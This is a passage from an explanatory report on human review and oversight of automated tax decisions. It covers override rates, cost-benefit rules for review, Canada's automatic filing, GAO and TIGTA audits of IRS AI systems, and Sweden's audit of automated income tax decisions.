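Teams A and B both override 20% of flags, but Team A removes most of the mistakes, while Team B adds more than it removes and does no better than overriding 200 flags at random. Team C's overrides are all correct, though it overturns only 2% of flags and might look like a rubber stamp.

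An override rate close to zero is still a useful warning if the authority knows that many flags are wrong. About half of the returns that the IRS's identity-theft filters stop are legitimate, so a reviewer who upheld them all couldn't be checking properly. A very low rate would be much less worrying for a filter that is nearly always right. To tell the three teams apart, the authority has to find the correct answer for a sample of the flags they upheld as well as those they overturned.

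Who benefits from the overrides also matters. *Man and machine* cites a study of criminal sentencing in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. A tax authority that recorded only the total number of overrides would miss a pattern like this.

Reversals on appeal are useful because someone outside the original team has looked at the case. But they cover only people who appealed, so they can't reveal any mistakes if nobody does. If reviewers let 100 wrong decisions through, and ten of the people affected appeal and nine win, the reversal rate is 90%, but it doesn't show that the other 91 still owe money they shouldn't.

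A reversal doesn't always mean the reviewer did a bad job, either. If Luis finds his son's school records only after the IRS has refused his credit, an appeals officer may rightly allow it on evidence the first employee never had. And a low reversal rate may mean the appeal body shares the authority's mistake. Dutch parents kept losing in court for years while the Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing rule, so the appeal results made the authority's decisions look sound.

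## How much human review should a tax authority keep?

Reviewers catch only some mistakes, and every review takes staff time and keeps the taxpayer waiting. Lawyers and governments disagree about how much review is worthwhile. Some want a person involved at every important step, or at least wherever the law calls for judgment. Others want officials to review only cases that software flags or taxpayers dispute, or want more effort put into testing the system as a whole.

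### A person at every pivotal stage

Bernardo Mesquita, a lawyer at the Portuguese firm Morais Leitão, argues in *The challenges of implementing AI-based solutions in tax authorities’ decision-making processes* that humans should intervene at every key stage. He would ban fully automated binding tax rulings. The trade magazine that published his article also reports that French officials use AI to find undeclared swimming pools and verandas but always keep a person involved.

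The best argument for this position is accountability. If nobody fully understands a decision, the taxpayer can't tell what to dispute, and the authority and the software's designer can each blame the other. An official who has to adopt the decision must be able to give reasons for it. Mesquita also wants authorities to tell people when AI handles their case and to compensate those it harms.

He doesn't define "pivotal", though, and the number of staff needed depends on what the word covers. If it covered every US individual return, spending five minutes on each of the 139 million that the IRS had processed by mid-April 2026 would take nearly 7,000 full-time employees. In January 2026, the IRS had about 17,500 people for all its audits and collection.

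A quick human review may also achieve little, even at a pivotal stage, if the reviewer simply accepts the computer's figure. Aslett, González and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Tax and Customs Administration*, a technical note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describe a scenario based loosely on what they have seen in practice. Auditors propose a large adjustment because their computer system suggested it and has worked well for them before. The taxpayer agrees immediately, and the auditors wonder whether they should have looked more closely.

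### Three tests of the line between rules and judgment

A narrower position, close to Finland's law, is that a tax authority should automate mechanical powers and leave discretionary ones to officials. In his paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Nathwani calls a power discretionary if someone has to weigh several factors to reach a decision.

The argument for the distinction is partly technical. A programmer can write a rule for a late return because only a few facts matter, but nobody can list in advance every circumstance that might excuse the delay or say how much weight each deserves. A fixed-rule program ignores any circumstance its programmer left out. A learned model doesn't need the list, but it copies the weights in its training data. In one of Nathwani's examples, the data give too much weight to how late a payment was, so the model does too, whatever mitigating factors the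 taxpayer has.

Suppose Priya, a British taxpayer, files her return on February 20, after the January 31 deadline. A program compares the dates and charges her £100. This penalty is clearly mechanical, because an official would have no judgment to make. The most likely mistakes are in the records, such as a return that HMRC received but didn't log.

Priya then appeals because she was in hospital from January 25 to February 12. UK law cancels the penalty if she had a reasonable excuse and filed without unreasonable delay once it ended. Software can check that the hospital stay covered the deadline, but whether the eight days she took to file after leaving were too long depends on how ill she still was and what else she had to deal with. HMRC could let software accept the clearest excuses and require an official to read and consider the explanation before any refusal.

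Residency is harder to classify. Anyone who spends at least 183 days of a tax year in the UK is resident there for tax, but counting those days requires accurate travel records, and the ones HMRC used to check child benefit claims proved unreliable. Below 183 days, residency can depend on a person's home, work and family, and it may not be obvious whether a flat that someone rarely uses counts as a home. A mistake can be expensive because UK residents generally owe tax on foreign income too.

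A related penalty can apply when a company gives up UK tax residence without making the required arrangements to pay its exit tax. The penalty can be as large as the unpaid tax. HMRC has rarely imposed it, according to Nathwani, so a model would have few past cases to learn from.

The distinction therefore works better for individual questions than for whole powers. Priya's penalty depended at first on two dates, but it required judgment once she replied. The distinction also leaves out how reliable the data are and how much money is at stake, both of which matter when an authority decides where to assign its reviewers.

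### Testing the system instead of every case

Nathwani expects authorities to use AI for discretionary decisions. He doesn't want to keep it out of them permanently, but he wants safeguards that taxpayers can enforce in court. He points out that a faulty model may affect everyone, while a biased official can decide only so many cases. But he considers it "a waste of public resources" for officials to redo every decision, because the authority would pay for the same work twice and lose the consistency that software offers.

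He proposes a trial period instead. After testing a model and putting it into use, HMRC would have officers decide a share of the cases themselves, perhaps 50%, before taxpayers hear the result. The officers would have the same information as the model but wouldn't see its answer, so they wouldn't be tempted to agree with it. If the results differed by more than a published margin, HMRC's Commissioners would decide whether to retrain the model, drop it or keep using it. If the results were within the margin, the share would fall to perhaps 25%, and later to none. Annual audits would continue.

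Taxpayers would also have a right to know when AI had decided their case and why. HMRC might have to use simpler models at first because it can't reliably explain the complex ones. Parliament would probably have to legislate too. In *Marano v HMRC* (2024), a Court of Appeal judge wrote that section 103, the law that lets HMRC use computers for officers' tasks, was not intended to authorise AI.

This trial's weak point is that the officer and the model share the same information. If both relied on the outdated custody record in Luis's case, both would refuse his credit, and their agreement would count as a success. HMRC could fix this by asking some taxpayers for fresh evidence. The proposal also lets the Commissioners keep a model that has failed the test, although they would have to publish that decision.

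International guidance also focuses heavily on oversight of the system as a whole. Aslett and colleagues list ten actions for responsible use, and only one, "Where Appropriate, Keep a 'Human-in-the-Loop'", is about review. Others include keeping an inventory of AI uses, assessing the risks of each new one and evaluating how well it performs. The note gives its authors' views rather than the IMF's, but a later IMF note by Aslett, Cantens and colleagues (2025) refers readers to the same list.

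The OECD's general principles for AI, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, don't set a level of human review. The OECD accepts that public bodies often need more practical guidance, and its forum of tax authorities has a project to turn the principles into tools. According to Stenbøg, this work includes a framework covering the life cycle of an AI project. For now, the wording "where appropriate" means each authority has to decide for itself when a review is worthwhile.

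### When does a review pay for itself?

As a simple rule, human review is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the review plus the harm caused by the delay. The expected harm prevented is the chance of an error, times the harm the error would do, times the chance that the reviewer catches it.

Suppose 10% of a system's decisions are wrong and each mistake costs someone $400. Each review costs $15, including $10 of staff time and $5 to the taxpayer for the wait. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes, the average review prevents $20 of harm (0.10 × $400 × 0.5) and is worth doing. If they catch 30%, it prevents only $12 and isn't. Reviewers must catch 37.5% of the mistakes to break even. An authority might therefore gain more by giving reviewers better evidence than by hiring more of them.

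Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If reviewing 1,000 cases costs $15,000 and catches half of the 100 mistakes, it prevents $20,000 of harm, for a net gain of $5,000. But if reviewers also wrongly overturn 2% of the 900 correct decisions, they create 18 new mistakes. At $400 each, these cause $7,200 of harm, which turns the gain into a loss of $2,200.

The calculation also shows why reviewing only exceptions is appealing. In the table, software flags 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain most of the mistakes. Reviewers again catch half, and the table excludes any mistakes they add.

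| | Cases | Mistakes | Harm prevented by review | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 70 | $14,000 | $3,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 30 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

Reviewing only the flagged cases yields a net gain of $11,000, compared with $5,000 for reviewing every case. The 30 people with mistakes in their unflagged cases can still object, and an official gets involved only if they do. This is a strong argument for reviewing only exceptions and objections, provided that the flags are accurate and people who have been wronged do object.

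### What the calculation leaves out

An average can hide severe harm to a few people. If 98 of the 100 mistakes cost $100 each and the other two cost $15,100 each, the average is still $400. A family that loses $15,100 may miss its rent, and the money the authority saves by skipping reviews doesn't help that family. The authority could send every decision above a certain amount to an official, whatever the average is. It could set a lower limit for people on low incomes, for whom even $400 may be a serious loss.

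The authority also has a financial reason to underestimate harm, because it pays for human review from its own budget while the taxpayer bears most of the cost of a mistake.

Some rights apply even when a review costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose HMRC wrongly refuses 10% of excuses like Priya's, reviewers would catch 80% of these mistakes, and a review costs £20. With £100 at stake, the average review prevents £8 of harm, so it isn't justified under the rule. But Priya may reasonably expect someone to consider her explanation before she has to pay, and the law may require it. The rule is therefore more suitable for deciding where to add reviews than which rights to remove.

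The rule is also of little use if the authority doesn't know its error rate. If each mistake does $400 of harm and reviewers catch half of them, review breaks even when 7.5% of decisions are wrong. An authority that assumes a 10% error rate when the true rate is 5% wastes money on review. If it assumes 5% when the true rate is 10%, people suffer losses that review could have prevented at a lower cost. Nobody has published a reliable error rate for the IRS's math error corrections.

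### Why check cases that nobody flagged?

The table shows 30 mistakes among the 800 unflagged cases, but an authority that reviews only flagged cases would not know that number. Its reviewers would find the same 35 mistakes in the 200 flagged cases even if the unflagged cases contained 120. Complaints wouldn't establish the number either, because many people affected by a mistake never complain.

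A random sample can show how often the system makes mistakes in cases it doesn't flag. Suppose a larger office has 80,000 unflagged cases and picks 800 at random. An ordinary reviewer would miss half of the mistakes, which would make the system look better than it is, so the office pays $60 per case for a thorough check that includes asking taxpayers for evidence. If the check finds 30 mistakes, the rate in the sample is about 4%, and the true rate is probably between 2.5% and 5.5%. That is below the break-even point, so the office can leave the other cases alone. If the check finds 120 mistakes, the rate is about 15%, and the office should review many more cases.

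The sample costs $48,000 and corrects 30 mistakes, which is worth $12,000, so it would fail the cost rule if those corrections were its only benefit. Its main value is the information it provides about the true mistake rate. If that rate were 15%, an ordinary review of all 80,000 cases would prevent $2.4 million of harm at a cost of $1.2 million, but without the sample the office would have no reason to do that review.

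The sample of cases for human review has to be random. If employees picked cases that looked odd to them, they would probably choose cases like those the software already flags, and the sample wouldn't represent the rest. Germany's requirement that officials fully review some randomly chosen returns guards against this, though its value depends on whether the officials look beyond the file.

### The two thirds of returns that Canada can't complete

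The law limits how much an authority can automate. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) could complete only about a third of returns from the information available to it, and only if people confirmed their marital status and housing details. Laurin (2026) cites this estimate, from work he co-wrote in 2022, in *Simple on Paper, Complex in Practice*, a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank. He also cites a later estimate of 29% of families. According to that later study, the CRA could probably assess more than half of the poorest fifth of families automatically, but at most 20% of families in the top half.

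Most of the missing information is known only to the taxpayer. Employers and banks report wages and interest, but nobody routinely tells the CRA what a family spent on childcare, medical bills or moving for a job. The CRA also lacks data on self-employment and rental income. A better model wouldn't supply these facts. The estimate concerns preparing returns rather than checking them, but software that lacks the data to fill in a childcare claim generally can't verify one either.

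The Canadian government nonetheless plans to automate some simple returns. Under its proposal, the CRA would prepare a return for certain low-income people who owe no tax and haven't filed. They would have 90 days to correct it, after which the CRA could file it for them. Review would therefore depend on the person objecting, which people in this group may find hard to do. Laurin lists distrust of government, poor health and language barriers among the reasons people don't file.

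Laurin warns that a completed form can look more reliable than it is. Suppose Chloe earns C$4,000 from an employer and C$3,000 from delivery work that the CRA doesn't know about. The Canada Workers Benefit initially pays 27 cents for each dollar earned above C$3,000, so she would get C$270 from the prepared return instead of C$1,080. She may not notice, because she owes no tax either way. Laurin cites a 2006 report that many Swedes who left out income had assumed the pre-filled form already contained everything.

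Still, Chloe is better off filing and getting C$270 than not filing and getting nothing. An official reviewing her return wouldn't learn about the delivery work without asking her. According to a law-firm article on Mondaq, François Boileau, Canada's Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, has recommended offering automatic filing to everyone with a simple return, whatever their income. He also described the size and complexity of the tax law as a barrier to automation.

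Simpler law would leave fewer questions for people to answer. Finland simplified its tax system as it automated filing. In *Automatic Tax-Filing is No Panacea*, Laurin (2026) argues that a reformed Canadian return could fit on a single page, and that automatic filing would become much more realistic if the provinces made similar reforms. But many of the rules that make automation harder exist because people's circumstances differ. For example, abolishing relief for medical expenses would make returns easier to automate but would raise taxes for people with large medical bills.

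## How do GAO and TIGTA check automated controls at the IRS?

A control is anything an agency does to prevent or catch errors, such as the IRS's weekly recheck of stopped refunds. GAO and TIGTA test these controls through oversight audits, in which an independent body examines the tax authority itself.

### From a topic to a recommendation

Members of Congress often ask GAO to review a topic, while TIGTA publishes its planned reviews each year. TIGTA's *Annual Program Plan* for fiscal 2026 combines reviews required by law, such as checks on how the IRS seizes property, with others TIGTA selects. In planning, TIGTA considers its earlier findings, requests from Congress, and suggestions from IRS and Treasury leaders. Managers often know where the weak points are, but TIGTA doesn't have to adopt their suggestions, only consider them.

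The auditors then choose a standard, which can come from a law, a White House memorandum, the agency's manual or published good practice. They need one to get from an opinion, such as "this model looks careless," to a finding the agency can check, such as that an entry lacks the stated benefit required by the IRS's own instructions.

Auditors at GAO and TIGTA collect documents and data, interview staff and run tests. For its March 2026 report on AI, GAO obtained the IRS's internal inventory of AI use cases and tested whether the required fields were complete and the dates consistent. GAO also checked for omissions by reading other documents and asking officials about tools that seemed to be missing.

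Government auditing standards require enough suitable evidence to support each finding. A useful finding also explains why the problem arose, because otherwise the recommendation may not fix it. GAO traced the gaps in the inventory partly to staff cuts, after which the IRS suspended its quality reviews of the entries.

GAO and TIGTA send the IRS a draft of each report, and the published version includes the agency's reply. The IRS can accept or reject each recommendation, and the auditors then track whether it carries out the ones it accepted. GAO began its AI review in April 2024 and published it almost two years later.

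### What do auditors measure against?

GAO writes the *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, which it last revised in May 2025. They cover the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. To apply them to a filter that stops refunds, the IRS would put someone in charge of it, work out how it could harm honest taxpayers, set up a procedure for releasing their refunds, keep accurate counts, and investigate when the counts look wrong.

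These standards apply to any federal programme, whatever technology it uses, so auditors can apply them to the fixed rule that corrected Dana's addition as well as to a learned model.

In June 2021, GAO added a framework specifically for AI, which it developed with experts from government, industry and nonprofit organisations. TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) summarises its four principles:

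- **Governance:** set clear goals, say who is responsible for what, employ people with the right skills and plan for the risks of AI.
- **Data:** record where the data came from and assess whether they are reliable and suitable for this use.
- **Performance:** define precise measures of success and test the system against them.
- **Monitoring:** keep checking the system in use, decide in advance how far its data or results may drift, and record any corrections.

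For the system that selected Luis's return, the data principle would require the IRS to check whether custody orders show where children live now. The monitoring principle would require it to notice if a score set in 2001 no longer fits how families live. GAO made a similar criticism of that system.

The framework is guidance that agencies don't have to follow, but they must follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal budgets and management.

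### When is AI "high-impact"?

OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on April 3, 2025. It replaced a 2024 Biden administration memorandum that used the categories "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting." In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) describes such memoranda as the instruments that turn broad principles into structures and procedures an agency can carry out.

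Under the new memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The law firm Akin Gump quotes this definition in its summary, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance*.

Whether an AI use counts as high-impact depends on what the agency does with the output. A language model that summarises meetings wouldn't normally qualify, but the same model would if the IRS relied on it to refuse Luis's credit. A risk score that an official reviews is harder to classify, because the official may rely on it heavily or hardly at all. But a model can still be high-impact when a person acts later in the process, since TIGTA has reviewed five high-impact IRS uses that help select cases for staff to work on.

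The memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must assess each use in writing, covering its purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects, according to ExecutiveGov. Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies*, another law firm's summary, adds that the agency must:

- train staff in AI and put safeguards in place so that people can intervene
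- offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions
- pause or stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum practices

An agency can waive a practice, but it must publish the waiver and the reasons for it. Agencies had until April 2026 to put the practices in place.

An agency could meet the requirement for human oversight without giving the official any better evidence than the model used. The requirement for remedies adds less in tax than in some other fields, because taxpayers already have appeal rights.

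### Three different things to test

Suppose the IRS requires an employee to check the age of a custody order before the agency freezes a parent's credit. An auditor can test whether this control is documented, runs as designed and produces correct outcomes.

The auditor reads the staff manual to see whether the IRS has documented the control, and looks for the date check in each of 100 case files to see whether the control runs as designed. To find out whether the outcomes are correct, she needs evidence of where the children lived, such as school records.

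Each test is harder than the one before, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the next. If the manual tells employees to accept any order less than ten years old, they may do the check in all 100 cases and still freeze the credit of a father like Luis, whose order dates from 2019. A good team can also get the right results without writing anything down, but the results may suffer when its members leave.

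### Research audits with undocumented models

The IRS uses research audits to help estimate how much tax people fail to report. In the 2019 filing season, it began testing AI to choose which returns to audit. It selected 4,000 returns with AI and 4,000 with the old method, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. The next year, it chose the entire sample of about 1,500 returns with the help of AI, and for 2021 it drew 4,000 returns from two AI samples.

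GAO reported in 2024 that the IRS hadn't finished documenting the models that choose its sample of returns. The IRS had not clearly recorded who was responsible for each step or which variables the models used. Analysts need to know how the models chose the returns because the IRS uses the sample to draw conclusions about all taxpayers. If the models select returns with business income more often, for example, analysts have to allow for this in their estimates.

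GAO also argued that poor records make it harder to keep knowledge within the agency and to use the models consistently. While reviewing the draft report, the IRS wrote a draft memo naming the people responsible and added the variables and code to a technical document. GAO's finding was about the records and doesn't show that the models chose the wrong returns.

GAO reported in March 2026 that between January and May 2025, the IRS's main research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or as part of their jobs. They made up about 10% of the unit's staff, and most had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The IRS later rehired some people it had dismissed but moved many of them to other work.

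### An inventory with gaps

In the same March 2026 report, GAO found at least one problem with 62 of the 126 entries in the IRS's June 2025 inventory of AI use cases. More than 25% of the use cases had no stated benefit, nearly 10% lacked a status or a stage of development, and at least 10% didn't list every unit involved.

If the inventory doesn't record what a tool was supposed to achieve, the IRS can't later tell whether it succeeded. The agency also relies on the inventory to identify high-impact uses that need an assessment, so a tool that isn't listed may never get one. A blank field doesn't harm taxpayers directly, though, and many entries concern internal work such as sorting job applications.

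The inventory also omitted several sensitive AI tools that the IRS's Criminal Investigation unit had under contract to gather information online and help build criminal cases. OMB presumes that several kinds of law enforcement AI are high-impact. Officials told GAO that the earlier rules hadn't been clear about commercial tools and that listing theirs might have revealed information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed list for sensitive tools, which would address most of the concern about disclosure.

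The IRS pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, and the responsible officials told GAO they hadn't known that the company used AI to do it. As of May 2025, the IRS hadn't checked its existing contracts for similar cases.

GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS had developed a model to help select returns for research audits, and two other units had started using it to choose audits based on risk. The IRS listed these as a single use because their goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries, since its framework calls for a new assessment when a system is used beyond its original setting. GAO has the better argument, because a bad choice may distort an estimate in a research sample, but in a risk-based programme it puts an honest taxpayer through an audit for little benefit.

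TIGTA had found the same problem with the inventory in its November 2024 evaluation. In July 2023, the IRS gave it a list of 33 AI projects, and TIGTA determined that 16 of them weren't AI. By February 2024, the IRS's list had grown to 68. TIGTA concluded that it couldn't independently establish which AI projects the IRS had, and attributed this partly to changing federal guidance.

TIGTA also tested whether one control worked. The IRS blocks certain AI websites because employees might type confidential information into them. Three months of network logs showed 531 attempts to open ChatGPT, and TIGTA found that the existing blocks were working. But employees had opened another AI site 191 times, because the security team had identified it as off-limits but never created a rule to block it. Another employee reached an AI site through a training platform. A review of the policy alone would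 not have revealed these gaps, and the IRS closed both after TIGTA raised them.

### What happens when a taxpayer types "debit card"?

TIGTA came closer to testing outcomes when it reviewed the chat tools for people who owe tax or haven't filed. The IRS counted nearly 25 million chatbot and voice bot sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from just over 5 million a year earlier. The collection chatbot gives answers that people have written in advance and can transfer the taxpayer to an employee for a live chat.

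In March 2025, TIGTA followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement. Some gave a broken link or offered a form without explaining how to fill it in. TIGTA also typed in 53 terms, and for 44 of them the chatbot didn't recognise the term or gave an inadequate answer. "Debit Card" brought back only the opening menu, and some other terms produced computer code. The Spanish version had no search box, according to TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026).

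The 83% failure rate for typed terms doesn't show how many taxpayers got a poor answer, because TIGTA doesn't explain how it chose the terms or report how often people type them. Someone who typed "payment plan" or used the menus might have had no trouble. TIGTA also tested only what the chatbot displayed, not whether taxpayers then paid the right amount or filed the right form.

The records on live chats were too poor to answer that question. One showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed no more than three. For 2023 and 2024, the IRS recorded 613,056 live chats but 635,684 codes for how they ended, because employees sometimes chose several codes for one chat and sometimes none.

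TIGTA calculated from the codes that 54% of chats went unresolved. That includes 136,838 that the taxpayer abandoned before reaching an employee, which the IRS doesn't count. Employees resolved about 58% of the chats they handled. That rate is a poor measure of whether people got the right answer, because the IRS counts a chat as resolved if the employee refers the taxpayer to another part of the agency.

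The records also made it impossible to confirm that a new control worked. An employee who has two taxpayers' accounts open may send one person's details to the other, so in April 2025 the IRS limited employees to one chat at a time. Its records for September to November 2025 still showed employees handling 2 to 11 chats at once. The likely cause is a known error in how the system measures chat length, which the IRS and its supplier hadn't fixed by December.

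The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025 without measuring how well it worked. The chatbot asked taxpayers whether its information was helpful and thanked them for their feedback, but the IRS did not collect or review the answers.

### Five high-impact models without complete records

In September 2026, TIGTA reported on five high-impact AI uses that were already helping the IRS choose its work. All five take data from the Compliance Data Warehouse, a large store of tax records for research and analysis. According to ExecutiveGov, two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21.

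Only one of the five had documents on how the IRS had tested the data, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. IRS staff said they had checked the data for all five and judged them suitable. They may well have done so, but without records neither the IRS's managers nor TIGTA can tell what the staff checked or repeat the checks when the data change.

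The concern is partly practical, because the warehouse's internal web page advises users not to rely on its data instead of the original systems for operational decisions, and choosing whom to audit is an operational decision. The warning doesn't show that the data are wrong. A copy may be adequate for ranking returns if someone has compared it with the source, and a written test would show whether anyone had.

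TIGTA's plan for the year included a project to determine whether the warehouse's data are reliable enough for AI. The main findings in both news accounts concern missing records, a narrower issue.

In response, the IRS said that on July 13, 2026, it had put in place standard procedures for evaluating data quality, and that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November. As of early October, there was no public confirmation that it had finished them.

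November is also seven months after OMB's deadline. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, but neither news account mentions the IRS switching off any of the five or obtaining a waiver. The IRS's research managers said that, as of July, they hadn't received guidance from the Treasury on applying the memorandum. That helps explain the delay, though OMB had given agencies a year to prepare.

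The IRS manual now requires independent reviews of all high-impact uses. If the IRS follows this requirement, auditors should be able to examine the assessments in the next oversight audit instead of reporting that some don't exist.

The table shows which of the three things each report tested.

| Oversight audit | Is the control documented? | Does it run as designed? | Are the outcomes correct? |
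|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on research-audit models, 2024 | Two gaps in the records | No finding | No finding |
| TIGTA on AI governance, 2024 | Inconsistent project lists | Gaps in the blocking of AI websites | No finding |
| GAO on the IRS's use of AI, 2026 | Problems with 62 inventory entries | Staff didn't always follow the inventory rules | No finding |
| TIGTA on collection chat tools, 2026 | No guidance for managing live chat | Unreliable records of the chat limit | Poor chatbot answers, but nothing on what taxpayers did next |
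| TIGTA on five high-impact uses, 2026 | Missing assessments and testing records | No finding | No finding |

In the five reports above, the auditors mostly tested documentation, but other GAO and TIGTA reviews have gone further. GAO found a flaw in how the Dependent Database scored returns. In its address-matching review, TIGTA found that a program accepted entries it should have rejected. In its review of selection models, TIGTA asked the IRS to compare the models' results with those of earlier methods.

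Auditors can reasonably start with the records, because reading the files on dozens of systems takes about as much work as testing one thoroughly, and missing records help them decide where to look more closely. But agencies may learn to produce good files, and an impact assessment can state that the data are suitable even if no one has checked them against their source.

### What can five cases show?

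Four of the five uses in TIGTA's September report lacked testing records. If those five are the only uses that fit the report's description, the findings cover the whole group, so no estimate is needed.

If the five cases are only part of a larger group, they are much weaker evidence of the overall failure rate. Even in a random sample, four failures out of five would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Writing "80 percent (4 of 5)", as TIGTA does, makes the result look more precise than it is. Still, even one missing assessment shows that the IRS's process didn't guarantee an assessment for every high-impact use.

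A small sample is even weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If all five had been in order, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 45%.

Larger samples narrow this range, but more slowly than many people expect. Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen refund holds and finds that every one was justified. If the true error rate were 1%, each hold would have a 99% chance of being justified, and the chance that all 300 were justified would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

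Even if 1% of all the holds were wrong, the auditor would therefore get a clean sample about one time in twenty. By the usual convention, a clean sample rules out only error rates above about 1%. An error rate of 2% would produce a clean sample only about 0.2% of the time, while a rate of 0.5% would do so about 22% of the time. As a rough rule, the highest plausible error rate after a clean sample is three divided by the number of cases sampled.

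Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many people the system affects. If the filter stops 2 million refunds a year, up to 20,000 people could have their refunds wrongly held without any of them appearing in the sample. The limit is also much higher for small groups. If only 30 of the 300 cases involve people who recently changed their names, finding no errors is still consistent with an error rate of about 10% among them.

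The calculation is valid only if the auditor recognises every error. If she compares each hold with the same records the filter used, she may miss half of the errors, and finding no errors in 300 cases would then be compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

To see whether employees handled several live chats at once, TIGTA read the transcripts of 40 employees and found that 24 had done so. Twelve of the 24 had at least one chat open with a taxpayer who had verified their identity and could therefore discuss confidential details. The sample wasn't random, because TIGTA picked the 40 at regular intervals from lists it had already narrowed to records suggesting overlapping chats. TIGTA points out that such a sample can't support conclusions about other employees, so 60% isn't an estimate for the whole staff. The result does show that the practice was common enough to deserve attention.

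### Recommendations without orders

Neither GAO nor TIGTA can make the IRS fix anything. The IRS agreed to all 21 recommendations in GAO's 2026 report and TIGTA's three reports, but agreeing can commit it to very little. For example, TIGTA recommended that the agency correct the error in how it measures the length of a chat. The IRS agreed, and promised to look for the cause with its supplier, decide what to do and then "make a recommendation regarding the appropriate steps."

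The IRS can also change course after agreeing to a recommendation. In November 2024, TIGTA recommended that the IRS speed up work on its new structure for overseeing AI. In March 2025, after a new administration had withdrawn the earlier federal policy, the IRS suspended its central reviews of AI uses and left oversight to the units that used them. It brought back expert review of high-impact uses in February 2026. TIGTA's tracking page lists both of its 2024 recommendations as open.

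All eight of GAO's recommendations from March 2026 were also still listed as open on its website, and GAO expected the IRS's formal progress letter in the fall. However, the IRS's February 2026 policy already explained when the rules apply to contractors' AI and how to treat sensitive law enforcement tools, which GAO called a positive step.

GAO and TIGTA often have the most influence before they publish their reports. The IRS documented its research-audit models while GAO's report was still a draft. The IRS also says it has repaired the chatbot's broken links, which TIGTA had raised a year before its report came out. These fixes were easy, and nobody had a reason to resist them. Rebuilding the chat records or assessing every high-impact model takes staff, and the IRS has fewer staff than before.

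Delays limit what readers can learn from a report about the IRS's current systems. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, makes this point in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, noting that GAO's March 2026 report relied on an inventory from the previous June. By December 2025, that inventory had grown by more than three-quarters. TIGTA tested the chatbot in March 2025 and published the results 15 months later. Some of that time lets the agency correct mistakes, which makes the findings more reliable. The delay does less harm for a penalty rule that rarely changes than for a model the IRS retrains every year.

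Outsiders can't check much of this work. GAO saw inventory entries that the IRS withholds from the public, and TIGTA removes restricted details before it publishes. The public inventory of January 2026 listed 61 IRS uses, and only one of the 16 involving information technology was labeled high-impact, according to FedScoop. NTU wants the government to explain how it decides what to withhold and which uses to call high-impact. Such an explanation would reveal far less to tax evaders than publishing a filter's thresholds.

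The most serious limit is that auditors rely heavily on the IRS's own records. GAO found the unlisted criminal investigation tools by looking beyond the inventory, but it can't question officials about tools that no one has identified as AI. TIGTA's error rates for the identity-theft filters are also based on the IRS's own classifications.

The auditors could avoid this problem by collecting their own evidence. They could choose 300 refund holds at random and ask the taxpayers for proof of identity. If a thorough check cost $60 per case, the test would cost $18,000, which is very little for a filter that stops millions of refunds. Getting replies would be harder than paying for the test, because people who missed the IRS's letter might miss the auditors' letter too.

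TIGTA's fiscal 2026 plan includes a review of how accurately the Taxpayer Protection Program resolves suspected identity theft. The program runs the identity checks on stopped refunds. The review could test outcomes directly, particularly if TIGTA samples cases in which nobody replied.

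## How do audit bodies in other countries check automated tax decisions?

Sweden's national audit office has looked at automated income tax decisions, the Dutch one at algorithms across government, and the Australian one at how the tax office manages its AI. These audits tested different things, so a poor result in one country doesn't mean its tax decisions are less accurate than another country's.

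### Swedish tax decisions got faster, but who checked them?

*Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), by the Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen), deals most directly with tax. The office examined income tax for private individuals, parental benefit at the Social Insurance Agency and learner's permits at the Transport Agency. In 2019, the Tax Agency's software handled 89.7% of returns from individuals and sole traders without a caseworker, up from 86.9% in 2015. The software applied fixed rules, and none of the 13 agencies that answered the auditors' survey let AI make a decision.

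The auditors asked whether automation had made decisions more efficient without weakening legal certainty, which takes priority under Swedish law. Legal certainty means, among other things, that people can foresee the legal result of their actions and that an agency treats like cases alike. The auditors counted a process as more efficient if it had become faster without costing more, or cheaper without becoming slower. To judge whether an agency could ensure correct decisions, they looked for clear responsibility, reliable information in the IT systems, risk analyses that led to action, and regular checks of past decisions.

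The auditors interviewed 17 people at the Tax Agency, read its risk analyses and evaluations, and used the agency's own figures on costs and timing. The methods they list don't include rerunning the software or independently checking a sample of tax returns.

The results on speed were good. In 2019, 37% of these taxpayers received their final tax decision in April. In 2014, the first batch of automated decisions didn't go out until June, when 38% received theirs. The cost of handling individuals' returns halved between 2012 and 2019, from 1.3 billion to 650 million kronor.

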